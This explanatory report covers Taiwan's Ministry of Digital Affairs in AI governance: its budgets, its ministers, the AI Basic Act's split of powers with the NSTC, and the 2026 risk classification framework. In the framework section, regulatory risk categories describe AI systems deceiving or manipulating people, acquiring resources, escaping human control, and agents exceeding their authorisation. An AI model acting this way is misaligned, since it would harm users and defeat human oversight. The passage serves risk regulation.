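# Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and its role in AI governance

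## What is the Ministry of Digital Affairs, and how did AI become part of its work?

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA, 數位發展部) is the cabinet ministry for telecommunications, digital infrastructure, cybersecurity, government data and the software industry. It opened on 27 August 2022. The list of duties in its founding law does not mention AI. MODA's AI work grew out of its other duties, mostly through supporting companies that make or use AI. It shares AI work with the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which makes research policy and funds research.

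Both belong to the Executive Yuan (行政院), the cabinet, which the premier heads. Taiwan Politics Database counts 31 ministries and agencies under it. The Legislative Yuan, the parliament, passes laws and may cut the government's budget but not raise it. Opposition parties have held most of its seats since early 2024, which has considerably affected MODA's funding.

A basic act (基本法) is a statute that sets out principles for a field and instructs the government to act on them, usually by making or amending more detailed laws. It ranks no higher than other statutes and generally contains no penalties for companies or citizens. A competent authority (主管機關) is the body that a law names as responsible for it. MODA is the competent authority for the Cyber Security Management Act, *資通安全管理法* (2025), and the NSTC is the competent authority at national level for the AI Basic Act, in force since 14 January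 2026.

### Founding and legal duties

President Tsai Ing-wen proposed a digital ministry in her inaugural speech in May 2020, and the legislature approved the cabinet's plan on 28 December 2021, according to Focus Taiwan, the Central News Agency's English service. The ministry took over its work from the National Communications Commission (the telecoms and broadcasting regulator), the cabinet's cybersecurity department, the National Development Council, and the ministries for transport and for economic affairs (Taipei Times, 2022). The law capped its staff at 598, with 300 posts open to people from outside the civil service, OCAC News reported.

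In an August 2022 notice, the cabinet (行政院, 2022) transferred dozens of provisions of the telecoms law to MODA but left some matters, such as station identification and radio interference, with the old regulator. MODA therefore shared jurisdiction from its first day, even in telecoms, where its legal powers are most detailed.

Its Organization Act, which the Presidential Office published as 總統府's *數位發展部組織法* (2022), gives it ten duties:

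1. national digital development policy, and the regulations that go with it;
2. planning and management of communications and digital resources;
3. conditions for applying digital technology, and training of talent;
4. policy, regulations, major projects and resources for digital-economy industries;
5. policy, regulations, major projects and resources for national cybersecurity;
6. government digital services, data governance and open data;
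7. digital infrastructure, including technical standards and equipment inspection rules;
8. international exchange and cooperation;
9. skill standards for the government's IT and security staff;
10. other matters of digital development.

AI became part of MODA's work mainly through its duties in industry, data and security. The industry duty lets MODA pay for AI tools, training and testing. Under the data and government-services duty, it collects training text for language models and runs an AI platform for other government bodies. That platform is still small. Wang Cheng-ming, a MODA department head, told legislators in November 2026 that central ministries use about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a year, according to 報新聞's *個資外洩頻傳 林宜敬：72小時內修補、通報、通知客戶* (2026). At a thousand tokens per exchange, that is fewer than 300 exchanges a day for the whole central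 government. On security, the cybersecurity institute under MODA warned on 3 December 2026 that attackers had been using AI tools since mid-year to scan agencies and companies indiscriminately, according to the summary in 鉅亨網's *#數發部 新聞*.

None of the ten duties lets MODA approve an AI model before release, order one off the market or fine its maker. An organization act only assigns fields of work, so the power to compel anyone has to come from another statute. MODA's industry agency, for instance, collected NT$300,000 in fines in 2023, all under the Personal Data Protection Act. Each trade's regulator oversees the use of AI in that trade. The Financial Supervisory Commission, for example, issued its own AI principles for banks and insurers in October 2023.

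### The Administration for Digital Industries

Most of MODA's AI spending goes through the Administration for Digital Industries (ADI, 數位產業署), one of two agencies under the ministry. The other handles cybersecurity. ADI's industrial work originated in the Ministry of Economic Affairs. A cabinet table of amendments, 行政院 (2023), records one handover, in which MODA replaced the economics ministry as leader of the cybersecurity-industry group of the national cybersecurity task force.

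ADI's founding law mentions AI, unlike its parent ministry's. The English text from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2022) gives ADI a promotional role, "providing guidance and incentives" for innovation in AI, big data and other digital-economy industries. The Chinese text, 總統府's *數位發展部數位產業署組織法* (2022), also makes ADI responsible for planning policy and drafting regulations for digital industries, and allows it to employ up to 100 contract specialists. In 2025 it budgeted for 21 of them, in a staff of 163. Its platform-economy division handles the AI industry, along with e-commerce, electronic signatures and digital content.

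There are two versions of ADI's 2025 budget, both from the agency itself (數位發展部數位產業署), one totaling NT$4.54 billion and the other NT$2.22 billion. The larger is very probably the proposal and the smaller the enacted budget. The smaller one's title lacks the character 案 ("bill"), which the ministry (數位發展部) included in the title of its 2024 proposal. Its amounts for foreign travel and the director's allowance are also both exactly 60% lower than in the larger version, which looks like an across-the-board cut by legislators. The table is based on this reading.

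| ADI budget for 2025, NT$ million | Proposed | Enacted (inferred) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI applications for industry, with training | 489.5 | 320.1 | −35% |
| AI tools and subsidies for pilot projects | 184.4 | 11.0 | −94% |
| AI testing environment | 80.0 | 44.0 | −45% |
| Shared software base, including AI computing | 517.7 | 217.7 | −58% |
| Anti-fraud and digital trust | 358.1 | 358.1 | none |
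| All of ADI | 4,538.5 | 2,216.1 | −51% |

Funding for the three programs with AI in their names fell from NT$754 million to NT$375 million, about a sixth of ADI's remaining budget. The anti-fraud program was not cut and became the agency's largest single item. Grants and subsidies of all kinds fell from NT$1,081 million to NT$29 million, which removed most of the incentives at an agency whose legal means are guidance and incentives. Of the remaining program money, 98% went to outside organizations that ADI commissions to do the work.

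For comparison, the legislature's across-the-board cut for 2024 took 5% from commissioned work and from subsidies to domestic groups. Funding has since recovered. On 18 November 2026, ADI's head, Lin Chun-hsiu, presented a proposed 2027 budget of more than NT$6.5 billion, about NT$1.2 billion more than the year before and nearly three times the 2025 figure. The committee postponed its decision, 報新聞 reported.

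### Three ministers

Audrey Tang, a free-software programmer, had been minister without portfolio for digital affairs since October 2016 and led MODA from its opening until 20 May 2024. Tang's ministry worked on AI testing and public consultation, setting up the AI Product and System Evaluation Center in 2023 and holding citizen assemblies. ADI meanwhile provided conventional industrial support. In 2023 it subsidized nine teams building AI products and offered small firms a software package for making their own AI tools, which 20 companies used. These numbers are small for a national program, though ADI credited the nine teams with bringing AI into 60 sites in Taiwan and nine abroad.

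Huang Yen-nun, a computer scientist from Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, was minister from 20 May 2024 to 1 September 2025. The clearest evidence of Huang's priorities is the 2025 budget proposal, which ADI completed after 8 August 2024. It included more shared computing power for software firms, common platforms for data and code, a national AI product certification system that other countries would recognize, and 4,000 AI training places. Part of this plan dated from Tang's term, when the cabinet approved the four-year software program in September 2023. Much of the proposal was cut. The smaller version funds the operation of an existing pool of 40 graphics processors, leaves out the data and code platforms, and has 2,500 training places. It would therefore be a bit unfair to judge Huang's term by what MODA delivered on AI in 2025.

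Lin Yi-jing, a software entrepreneur and author, became minister on 1 September 2025. A month later, in the foreword to the ministry's sustainability review, *永續發展目標自願檢視報告* (數位發展部, 2025), the minister put the AI industry first among four priorities, ahead of cybersecurity, fraud and digital government, and promised shared AI applications and wider access to computing power. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026) reports that Lin met officials and technology companies in Washington in September 2026 to discuss both subjects. On 15 September, Lin donated two of the minister's own books to the ministry's collection of training text to encourage other writers to do the same.

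On 22 September Lin said that government need not spend large budgets to lead the AI industry and should instead create the right environment, according to 台灣大紀元's *AI發展不能只靠政府 數發部長：民間力量進場* (2026). Some of ADI's rule-making fits that view. Twelve days earlier, it had revised its rules for a scheme to increase investment in AI start-ups, according to 數位發展部's list of new regulations. The 2027 budget request fits less well, though it does not flatly contradict Lin, because ADI spends on much besides AI. Still, his remark makes more sense as a view about who should build AI than as a plan to reduce the ministry's spending.

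Lin was still answering legislators' questions as minister on 18 November 2026. After that month's local elections there was talk of a new cabinet, but Premier Cho Jung-tai said on 1 December that it had not been discussed in depth (黃, 2026, *選後內閣該改組？*).

### Criticism of the ministry

People had high but differing expectations of MODA when it opened. Chiang Ya-chi, a law professor who heads the Taiwan Law and Technology Association, told the Taipei Times that Taiwan should have laws like the European Union's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, which bind large online platforms. In a resolution on the 2024 budget, legislators said MODA was founded to combat online fraud and judged its results poor, because police had recorded 27,072 fraud cases by September 2023, up from 21,089 in the same months of 2022. MODA answered that it mainly provided technical support. It pointed to tools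 that scan for suspicious advertisements and to more than 38,000 fraudulent web addresses that had stopped working by the end of 2023, after reports from law enforcement.

The case figures alone cannot show whether MODA did badly, because police, banks, telecoms companies and foreign platforms also affect them. But the two sides clearly disagreed about what the ministry was for. The claim that it had a supporting role fits poorly with ADI's budget, where fraud became the largest item.

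Another resolution on the same budget criticized MODA for opening a forum on digital law in 2022 to discuss AI legislation but producing no results. The ministry replied that the NSTC had led on AI law since a cabinet meeting in April 2023, and that MODA's own main task was to write test standards for AI products and check products against them. This is a better defense than the one on fraud. The resolution itself asked MODA only to pass industry's needs on to the NSTC, so it already recognized that the NSTC would draft the law.

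In a similar exchange at the November 2026 hearing, the legislator Lin Chun-hsien noted that a platform for sharing information about cyber threats had 2,350 members against a target of 4,000. The minister answered that the government cannot force companies to join, but that companies had seen from recent attacks why they should.

In June 2026, staff at the cybersecurity institute that MODA oversees came under suspicion of using an internal flaw to access sensitive data. Chen Ching-lung, a legislator from the opposition Taiwan People's Party, proposed cutting the institute's subsidy by NT$10 million. The ministry admitted management failings and promised a review by the end of the month, according to 中央社's *資安院內部駭侵案 數發部承認管理疏失6月底檢討* (2026).

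## Who wrote the AI Basic Act, and how does it divide power between MODA and the NSTC?

The NSTC wrote the first official draft of the AI Basic Act, and MODA rewrote it as the cabinet's bill. Opposition legislators then named the NSTC as competent authority, although the cabinet had moved the work to MODA ten months earlier. MODA kept the task of writing the risk framework, which sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. Sector regulators kept nearly all the power to make binding rules.

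### From the NSTC's draft to the cabinet's bill

Legislators proposed an AI law years before the government did. Chang Chung-hsin (2026), in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, dates the first bill, from a group of 21 legislators, to May 2019. The Taiwan People's Party (TPP) proposed another in September 2022. Neither became law. According to Chuang and Ke, in *Has Taiwan's AI Basic Act stalled again?*, the NSTC announced in November 2023 that it would introduce a basic act and published a draft for comment on 15 July 2024.

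That draft set out seven principles, all of which are in the final Act: sustainable development, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security, transparency, fairness and accountability. Late in 2024, Chuang reported in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act set for 2025* that civil groups had objected to several provisions during the 60-day comment period, and that the NSTC still had to work out whether it or MODA would oversee the law.

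Legislators had already proposed three bills that competed with the NSTC's draft. One came from the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, and another from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), whose version was close to the NSTC's. The third, a joint bill from the KMT and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), would have made MODA the central authority for AI and set up ways to monitor AI safety and report serious incidents.

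The NSTC sent its draft to the cabinet on 22 October 2024. On 26 February 2025 the cabinet ordered MODA to take over. Chang gives the cabinet's reasons: uses of AI affect national security, the control of high-risk AI affects people's rights, and MODA was already responsible for AI risk management and data governance. The order made MODA responsible for getting the bill through the legislature and for interpreting the law once it passed.

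Public hearings began in April. In June the KMT legislator Ko Ju-chun, who chaired the Education and Culture Committee, put the bills on its agenda, according to Chuang and Wang in *Government, opposition legislators disagree over AI bill review process*. At the 11 June review, DPP legislators asked MODA to submit the cabinet's version by 15 July, but the ministry missed the deadline. The education and transport committees therefore met on 4 August without a cabinet bill. They agreed on only the title and three provisions, on promoting AI, incentives for industry, and open data for training, and left most of the rest to party negotiations.

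The KMT sharply criticized the delay. When officials said that ministries were still negotiating, the legislator Ko Chih-en replied "I don't buy it", the Taipei Times reported. Huang Chien-hao, also of the KMT, complained that the bill had been on hold for eight years. That overstates the delay, because it counts from a general AI action plan of 2017 rather than from a bill. MODA was also not solely responsible. It had been in charge of the bill for less than five months when it missed the deadline, and the cabinet had spent the previous four months deciding who should handle it.

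The cabinet approved a 17-article bill on 28 August 2025, one day before the legislative session ended. Law firms disagree about how much MODA had changed the NSTC's draft. K&L Gates' *Taiwan's Executive Yuan Has Passed the Draft Bill of the Basic Act* (2025) calls the bill a slightly revised version. Lee and Li's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act Comparison* finds the same principles but more detailed duties for government, including rules on who is liable when high-risk AI causes harm.

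### What the cabinet's bill would have given MODA

The same firms also differ, more importantly, on how much power the bill would have given the ministry. According to K&L Gates, MODA itself would have had to issue regulations restricting or banning harmful AI. That would have made the ministry Taiwan's general AI regulator.

This is very probably a misreading. TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025), another law firm's summary, goes through the bill article by article. Article 8 put the duty to prevent unlawful uses on the government as a whole. Article 9 had MODA create the risk framework, which sector regulators would then use to write rules where they saw a need. Lee and Li likewise describe restrictions and bans as a matter for "the government". The K&L Gates alert, dated 8 October, also treats the bill's submission to the legislature as still to come, although the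 cabinet had decided on the submission nearly six weeks earlier, which gives some reason to doubt the rest of the alert.

The bill would have given MODA one real gain, a say in how existing laws apply to AI in every sector. Many of those laws have no rule that fits AI. *Executive Yuan Releases its Version of Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, by Tseng and Cheng, explains that until the government amended them, the authority in charge of a field would have had to consult MODA on how to interpret and apply them, though MODA would not have had the final decision.

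### How the NSTC became the competent authority

By the time the cabinet's bill arrived, legislators had submitted as many as 14 alternative versions, according to Chuang and Kuo's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*. The Legislative Yuan passed the Act, which has 20 articles, on 23 December 2025, and it took effect when the president promulgated it on 14 January 2026. Lee and Li's *Draft of AI Basic Act Released* notes that the cabinet had wanted to choose the starting date itself, so the opposition's impatience changed the last article too.

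The KMT and TPP voted to make the NSTC the competent authority, and the DPP voted against. The DPP objected that basic acts traditionally name no authority, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). The NSTC had taken the same position in March 2025, so it had not asked for the role. Chang, who had no stake in the vote, agrees that basic acts usually leave the authority out.

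Neither Focus Taiwan's report nor Chang's history explains why the opposition chose the NSTC. Read alongside the 2024 bills, however, they show that some of the same legislators switched from MODA to the NSTC. Ko Ju-chun was among the leaders of the joint bill that named MODA. In the session that opened in February 2025, Ko and 36 colleagues proposed a bill that named the NSTC, and five other groups of legislators did the same. Hsu Yu-chen, who led one of those groups, appears to have made the same switch.

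The cabinet also gave MODA responsibility for the bill in February 2025. The opposition may have turned against the ministry once the government had chosen it, and the cuts to ADI's budget that year fit that explanation, but this is a guess based on timing. The NSTC may instead have been named because it had written the original draft and already coordinated research policy across ministries. Naming it took no power away from the government as a whole, since the NSTC and MODA belong to the same cabinet.

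### The division of powers, article by article

The Act gives MODA and the NSTC different kinds of work and leaves most decisions to neither. The table covers the articles relevant to this division. A sector authority (目的事業主管機關) is the ministry or commission that regulates a particular field, such as health or finance.

| Article | NSTC | MODA | Sector authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: who is responsible | Competent authority at national level | Not named | Handle everything within their own fields |
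| 5: preventing harm | Not named | Gives its view on what is high-risk; provides or recommends testing tools | Decide which products are high-risk |
| 6: strategy committee | Runs the secretariat | Not named | Their heads may be members |
| 16: risk rules | Not named | Promotes the risk framework; helps others write rules | Write the rules; restrict or ban harmful uses under existing law |
| 18: gaps in the law | Gives its view on how the Act applies | Not named | Decide, after consulting the NSTC |

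Under the second paragraph of Article 2, any matter within another regulator's field stays with that regulator. This leaves the NSTC responsible for the Act itself and for matters no other regulator covers, which is much less than the general authority over AI that Article 2 seems to grant.

MODA's role in Article 5 is similarly limited. When a sector authority finds that an AI product is a high-risk application, the product must carry a clear notice or warning. The authority has to consult MODA first, but the Act doesn't require MODA's agreement. MODA and "other relevant agencies" share the duty of supplying the testing tools, which are also for the sector authorities to use.

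Article 16 gives MODA its greatest influence, because sector authorities must follow MODA's framework when they write their own rules. However, they write rules only as their own risk management requires, and MODA cannot make them start. The article also requires sector authorities to restrict or ban uses that cause the harms listed in Article 5, but only "in accordance with laws and regulations", so an authority needs another statute to act on.

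Article 18 gives every part of government two years to bring its laws into line with the Act. Until then, a sector authority that finds no rule for a case applies the Act after consulting the central competent authority. The cabinet's bill gave that role to MODA, but legislators gave it to the NSTC in Article 2. This was MODA's clearest loss in December 2025, and it was the same task of interpretation that the cabinet had assigned to the ministry in February of that year.

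Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. The health ministry decides whether the program is high-risk, after asking MODA. It can test the program with tools that MODA supplies or recommends, and any rules it writes for such programs follow MODA's framework. If health law doesn't cover the point, the ministry works out how the Act applies, after asking the NSTC. If MODA thinks the program is high-risk and the NSTC reads the Act more narrowly, the Act has no procedure for settling the disagreement. The health ministry could choose between the two views, or the premier could step in.

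The AI Basic Act assigns some duties to "the government" without naming an agency. Article 17 requires the government to clarify who is liable for high-risk AI and to set up compensation or insurance, and Article 10 requires it to report every year on how well its AI support has worked. No agency is clearly responsible for all of a duty like liability, because medical devices and self-driving cars have different regulators and Article 2 gives each regulator its own part. One could argue, however, that such duties fall to the NSTC as competent authority.

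### The premier's strategy committee

The National AI Strategy Special Committee (國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會), which Article 6 requires the cabinet to set up, is above both bodies. The premier convenes scholars, civil groups, industry representatives, ministers, agency heads, and city and county leaders. They coordinate and supervise AI affairs nationwide and decide the national AI development guidelines (國家人工智慧發展綱領). The committee must meet at least once a year, and also in emergencies.

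The cabinet had not wanted it, but legislators insisted. According to Chang, the cabinet argued in a written report to legislators on 14 May 2025 that existing arrangements between ministries could deal with major or sudden AI events. Three ministers without portfolio already jointly chaired the cabinet's coordination meeting for digital policy and law, which had a working group on AI legislation.

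The best date for the committee's creation is 21 May 2026, a little over four months after the Act took effect. Some accounts date it to March, which is probably too early, because Premier Cho Jung-tai was still telling the cabinet on 21 May that it would establish the committee (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee*, 2026). *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee* (Chung, 2026) also reports the announcement as that day's news.

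Cho chaired the first meeting on 23 June. According to 中央社, the meeting settled on a vision of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that does not leave Taiwan wholly dependent on foreign models and data, and chose education, medicine, finance and justice as the fields in which to demonstrate it. 三立新聞網 reported that Cho wanted Taiwan to become known for using AI well, in addition to manufacturing. These aims concern industry and culture more than regulation, and they do not address which body is responsible for what.

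Two committee members, Taipei mayor Chiang Wan-an and Taichung mayor Lu Shiow-yen, both of the KMT, were absent, according to NOWnews. This looks awkward for a party that had fought for the committee, though mayors miss meetings for many reasons and two absences don't amount to a boycott.

The NSTC leads the drafting of the development guidelines, and the committee reviews them. This gives the NSTC a different sort of influence from MODA's, because whoever prepares a committee's papers can shape what its members discuss, even without a vote. But the premier makes the final decision, including on MODA's main product, the risk framework. MODA could write the framework but needed the cabinet's approval to issue it. MODA's *第24次主管會議紀錄* (2026) records that on the day Cho announced the committee, the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, asked staff to press the cabinet to approve the framework by the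 end of May. It came out on 7 July.

### Rivals, or a workable split?

Chuang and Kuo report that, before the committee had met, critics of the Act argued that the committee would duplicate the cabinet's existing coordination, creating overlapping responsibilities and slowing decisions. The cabinet had made essentially the same argument in May 2025. The critics also asked whether MODA or the NSTC would manage the detailed regulations under the Act.

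Since losing that argument, the government has mostly responded by describing cooperation. Cho said the committee would coordinate AI work across the government. In New York on 29 September 2026, MODA's deputy minister, Hou Yi-hsiu, described the Act and the risk framework as ways to work with other ministries and industry to keep AI safe, according to Newtalk. This doesn't really address the complaint that there were too many coordinators. Chang answers it better by saying the new committee will take over part of the old coordination meeting's work. If the cabinet lets that happen, most of the duplication will go away.

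There is little evidence of a struggle between MODA and the NSTC. The open conflict over the Act was between the cabinet and the opposition, and the two bodies were on the same side, both telling legislators that certain provisions were inadvisable. The cabinet ordered the draft moved from the NSTC to MODA, and there is no sign that MODA lobbied for it or that the NSTC resisted. The two have cooperated badly at least once, though this was a failure to help rather than a fight over authority. An investigation by the Control Yuan, the state's watchdog over officials, found that the NSTC's language-model team had to gather Chinese training text largely on its own.

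The charge of avoiding responsibility is more plausible. The NSTC wanted no authority named, and the cabinet's bill named none. Huang Chien-hao told the August hearing that officials kept answering that they could only "assist" with personal data protection. But basic acts normally leave out the authority, and the cabinet's bill did give MODA specific tasks by name. The charge fits best where the final Act assigns a duty to "the government" without naming an agency, as it does for liability.

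Otherwise, the split looks workable, partly because it is not new. The cabinet's coordination meeting had already made MODA responsible for the risk framework, a bill on data sharing and the testing of AI products, while other ministries handled their own laws. The Act turned much of this practice into statute. It also added the NSTC's title, its secretariat and its role in interpretation, which fit a little awkwardly with the older arrangement. In September 2026, for example, an NSTC deputy head, Su Chen-kang, explained that the government would spend two years building risk management and data governance for AI, according to 謝 (2026), in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*. The cabinet had cited those same two subjects as grounds for giving the law to MODA.

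The balance may also shift toward MODA without an amendment to the Act. The NSTC's role under Article 18 lasts only while there are gaps in the law, and ministries are supposed to close them by January 2028. MODA's roles under Articles 5 and 16 have no end date. If the ministries finish on time, sector authorities will have fewer reasons to consult the NSTC but just as many to consult MODA.

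## How does MODA's risk classification framework work?

Under the risk framework, a sector authority lists the uses of AI in its field, checks each one against 20 types of risk, decides whether serious harm is possible and then chooses a response. By early December 2026, no authority was known to have formally declared a use of AI high-risk.

### Whom it binds

MODA published version 1.0 of its AI risk classification framework, *人工智慧風險分類框架*, on 7 July 2026, and it took effect the same day, according to 中央社. The main text is ten pages long, and another eight pages contain a checklist for officials to fill in and a table of examples.

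The framework is only reference material for companies and the public. It does not directly bind private users of AI, according to Tseng and Cheng in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*. But companies will have to obey the rules that authorities later base on it, Tseng adds in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*. A bank, for example, would have to follow any rule that the Financial Supervisory Commission bases on the framework, but not the framework itself.

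The framework excludes AI for military purposes, which stays under defense law. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, it presumably doesn't cover police use of facial recognition.

### Listing uses and identifying risks

An authority first records the purpose of each use of AI, the technology it relies on, and who develops, deploys, uses or is affected by it. These records cover both existing uses and those that companies are expected to adopt. Each use then needs its own assessment form with a row for each of 20 types of risk, so a ministry with 30 uses would have to fill in 600 rows.

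In the second step, officials compare each use with the framework's list of 20 risk subtypes.

| Group | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| A: technical flaws in the AI system | A1 security holes and attacks; A2 lack of transparency; A3 behavior that departs from human intentions; A4 dangerous capabilities; A5 privacy violations; A6 intellectual property; A7 unfair discrimination; A8 false or misleading information |
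| B: problems of use after deployment | B1 overreliance and unsafe use; B2 loss of human autonomy; B3 illegal content; B4 fraud and deepfakes; B5 cyberattacks; B6 agents exceeding their authorization |
| C: effects on society and the environment | C1 unhealthy competition between companies or countries; C2 concentrated power and unfair sharing of benefits; C3 inequality and worse jobs; C4 damage to the value of human creative work; C5 environmental harm; C6 cognitive warfare and information sovereignty |

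Assessors mark each risk subtype "yes", "no" or "not applicable". "No" means that the risk is relevant to the use of AI but too small to count, and "not applicable" means that the use has no source of that risk. The framework doesn't define how small a risk must be to be marked "no".

Three entries concern AI systems that people may be unable to control. A3 covers systems with badly set goals, which act against their developer's intentions or social values and produce unexpected results that are hard to correct. A4 covers abilities that could cause major harm, such as deceiving or manipulating people, acquiring resources without human help, or developing new abilities. A system may have these by design, or may develop or learn them later. B6 covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks using outside tools. An agent may drift from its instructions because its goals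 were incomplete or its surroundings changed, and may gain access to systems it has no permission to use. B6 also covers several agents triggering one another in chain reactions that neither developers nor users foresaw.

MODA changed these entries considerably in the first half of 2026. A questionnaire it sent to experts in January, printed in its human rights impact assessment, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026), had only 18 risk types, without B6 or C6. Its version of A3 included warnings that badly designed rewards could lead a system to threaten human interests and that highly autonomous systems might improve themselves and escape human control. In the July version, MODA removed these warnings from A3 but added B6 and wrote resource acquisition and loss of control into A4. The examples for A4 and B6 include deaths and threats to national security, while those for A3 mention only personal dignity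 and public ethics. An official worried about a system escaping human control would therefore probably record the risk under A4 or B6.

MODA doesn't name an international source for its list. Its English page, *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, calls the framework "aligned with international standards" but doesn't specify which ones. The framework itself mentions ISO 23894, on managing AI risk, and ISO 42001, on managing AI within an organization, but only as resources for companies that want to regulate themselves.

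Judging by its wording, MODA's list very probably started from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which combined many earlier lists of AI risks into one. The repository's headings include "overreliance and unsafe use", "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which match MODA's B1, C2 and A4 almost word for word. MODA regrouped the entries and added some of its own, but did not name the repository. Naming it would have helped officials look up the research behind an entry that the framework explains in two sentences.

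### The high-risk test

In the third step, the authority decides whether a use is a high-risk application by considering whether it could cause serious harm to national security, people's basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. The possibility of such harm is enough, even if none has occurred yet. A "yes" in any of the 20 rows makes the whole use high-risk.

At this point, officials must ignore existing safeguards, including laws, administrative measures and technical protections. Software that controls a life-support machine is therefore high-risk no matter how many fail-safes its maker has built in. Officials assess whether those fail-safes are good enough in the fourth step. This order prevents an authority from avoiding the high-risk label by pointing to a law that nobody enforces.

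Officials classify risks using the table of examples. They are instructed to consider how vulnerable disadvantaged groups are, and advised to consult experts from several fields on difficult cases. The framework has no numerical thresholds, such as a number of people affected or an amount of money lost.

They can also answer "cannot yet judge". The authority must then monitor the use, regularly collecting data and the views of the people concerned, and decide again when it next reviews its list. Since the framework sets no date for that review, a use could remain in this category for years.

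### Choosing a response

In the fourth step, the authority checks how well existing laws and measures cover each risk. Where coverage is partial, weak or missing, it plans new measures in proportion to the risk. The form has a box for noting whether each new measure might hold back innovation.

The mildest responses are meant to promote AI. An authority can help an industry write its own code of conduct, publicly praise companies that adopt one, or give them preference in government purchasing. It can also publish self-assessment checklists and set up an advice desk for small firms.

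Stronger responses restrict what companies do. An authority can demand information from them, or require them to tell people when they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated material. For more serious risks, it can require approval before use, with an impact assessment, an outside audit and records of how the system operates. The Act creates a duty to restrict or ban harmful uses, which the framework limits to cases where current technology cannot effectively control or reduce the risk.

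A high-risk finding triggers the Act's requirements for a warning and for rules on liability and compensation, and the framework makes the sector authority responsible for both. The finding does not by itself lead to approval requirements or a ban. The framework is a little stricter than *From principles to practice* (Tseng, 2026) suggests. In that summary, a high-risk finding leads the authority to consider a ban or strict controls, but under the framework, an authority that decided against both would still have to provide a warning and a liability rule.

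### An illustration: software that screens job applicants

To illustrate the four steps, suppose the Ministry of Labor assesses software that reads job applications, scores them and gives the employer a ranked list. The ministry has not published such an assessment.

To list the use, officials describe the software and how employers use it. They note that it is a language model or a scoring program trained on a company's past hiring, and that the parties concerned are the software company, the employer, its personnel staff and the applicants.

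**Identifying risks.** They mark "yes" for A7 because a program trained on past hiring decisions can learn the prejudice in them. A5 also applies because applications contain personal data. A2 applies if nobody can explain a score, and B1 applies if staff accept the ranking without checking it. B5, which covers cyberattacks, is probably "not applicable".

When assessing the risks, officials set aside the laws against discrimination. The framework's examples of serious harm to basic rights include systematic unequal treatment in hiring, so software that rejects or ranks large numbers of applicants is almost certainly high-risk. But the ministry could reasonably reach a different answer for a program that only checks whether applicants for a driving job hold a license.

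**Responding.** The Employment Service Act already forbids employers to discriminate by sex, age, marital status, disability and other grounds, or to demand private information unrelated to the job, as 媒角抵加News explains in *侯宜秀預告職場AI指引，招募、監控與資遣列入規畫* (2026). But an applicant who never sees the ranking will find it hard to use that law. Experts whom MODA consulted for the human rights assessment said that discrimination by AI may be harder to notice and prove because it may be spread over many separate cases. They also warned that human review can be a formality when the algorithm's output is in practice final. The ministry would therefore probably rate existing coverage as partial. It could require employers to tell applicants about the software, have outsiders compare the results for different groups, and make a person reconsider rejections. Since such measures can reduce the risk, it would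 have no grounds for a ban.

The high-risk label would add the warning and the liability rule. A warning on the product would mainly reach the employer, who buys the software, and might never reach the applicants. To inform applicants, the ministry would have to write a separate disclosure rule. The liability rule would probably help applicants more, because it would settle whether a wrongly rejected person should claim against the employer or the software company.

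### Is the test too broad?

A test that ignores safeguards could label many uses high-risk. MODA's table of examples lists at least one serious harm for each of the 20 subtypes. The example for environmental harm is large-scale AI training that uses enough electricity to affect Taiwan's carbon target, which could describe any very large data center. Medical software that regulators have checked thoroughly could also get the label, simply because its failure could kill someone.

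This is less of a problem than it first appears. Many of the examples of "serious" harm are systematic or large-scale, so an occasional mistake would not usually qualify. The fixed consequences are also fairly light. If a medical program is already well controlled, the label adds a notice and clearer liability, and both would benefit patients.

Under the framework, authorities should also consider the downsides of not using AI, including lost opportunities and weaker services, so that they don't become too cautious. This instruction is in the part on responses but refers to the stage when officials assess risk. Taken literally, it could let an authority decide that a use isn't high-risk because it is valuable. The better reading is that the benefits affect only the choice of response, because the test for high risk covers only harm.

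A bigger weakness is that authorities decide how broadly to define each use. A ministry that assesses "AI in recruitment" as a single use will probably have to label all of it high-risk, including programs that only draft job advertisements. If it assesses each kind of program separately, it can limit the label to those that rank or reject people. The second approach is more accurate but takes more work, and the framework doesn't require it. Two ministries could therefore both follow the procedure correctly and still treat similar software quite differently.

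Tseng sees this freedom as a strength because it lets regulators make proportionate decisions within their own fields. Tseng contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which applies directly to companies, sorts AI into risk tiers and prohibits some practices in every sector. The contrast is fair, but it comes from an article sponsored by Tseng's law firm, Lee and Li, and Tseng gives little attention to what happens if a regulator chooses to do nothing.

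MODA's nearest answer to such criticism is that it never intended to grade risks. According to the technology blog post *Day 4｜MODA 風險分類框架 × GCP 原生控制對照* (Fngi, 2026), deputy minister Hou Yi-hsiu has stressed that Taiwan chose "classification" (分類) over the "grading" (分級) used in Europe. This is true of the list of 20 subtypes, which are not ranked by danger, but less true of the third step, which grades uses on two levels by separating high-risk ones from all others.

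### The three impact assessments

When the legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, it also adopted a resolution giving MODA three months to work with the NSTC and the education and health ministries to assess AI's effects on children, human rights and gender. On 15 January 2026, the minister told MODA's digital strategy department to finish the assessments and the risk framework on schedule (數位發展部, *第20次主管會議紀錄*, 2026).

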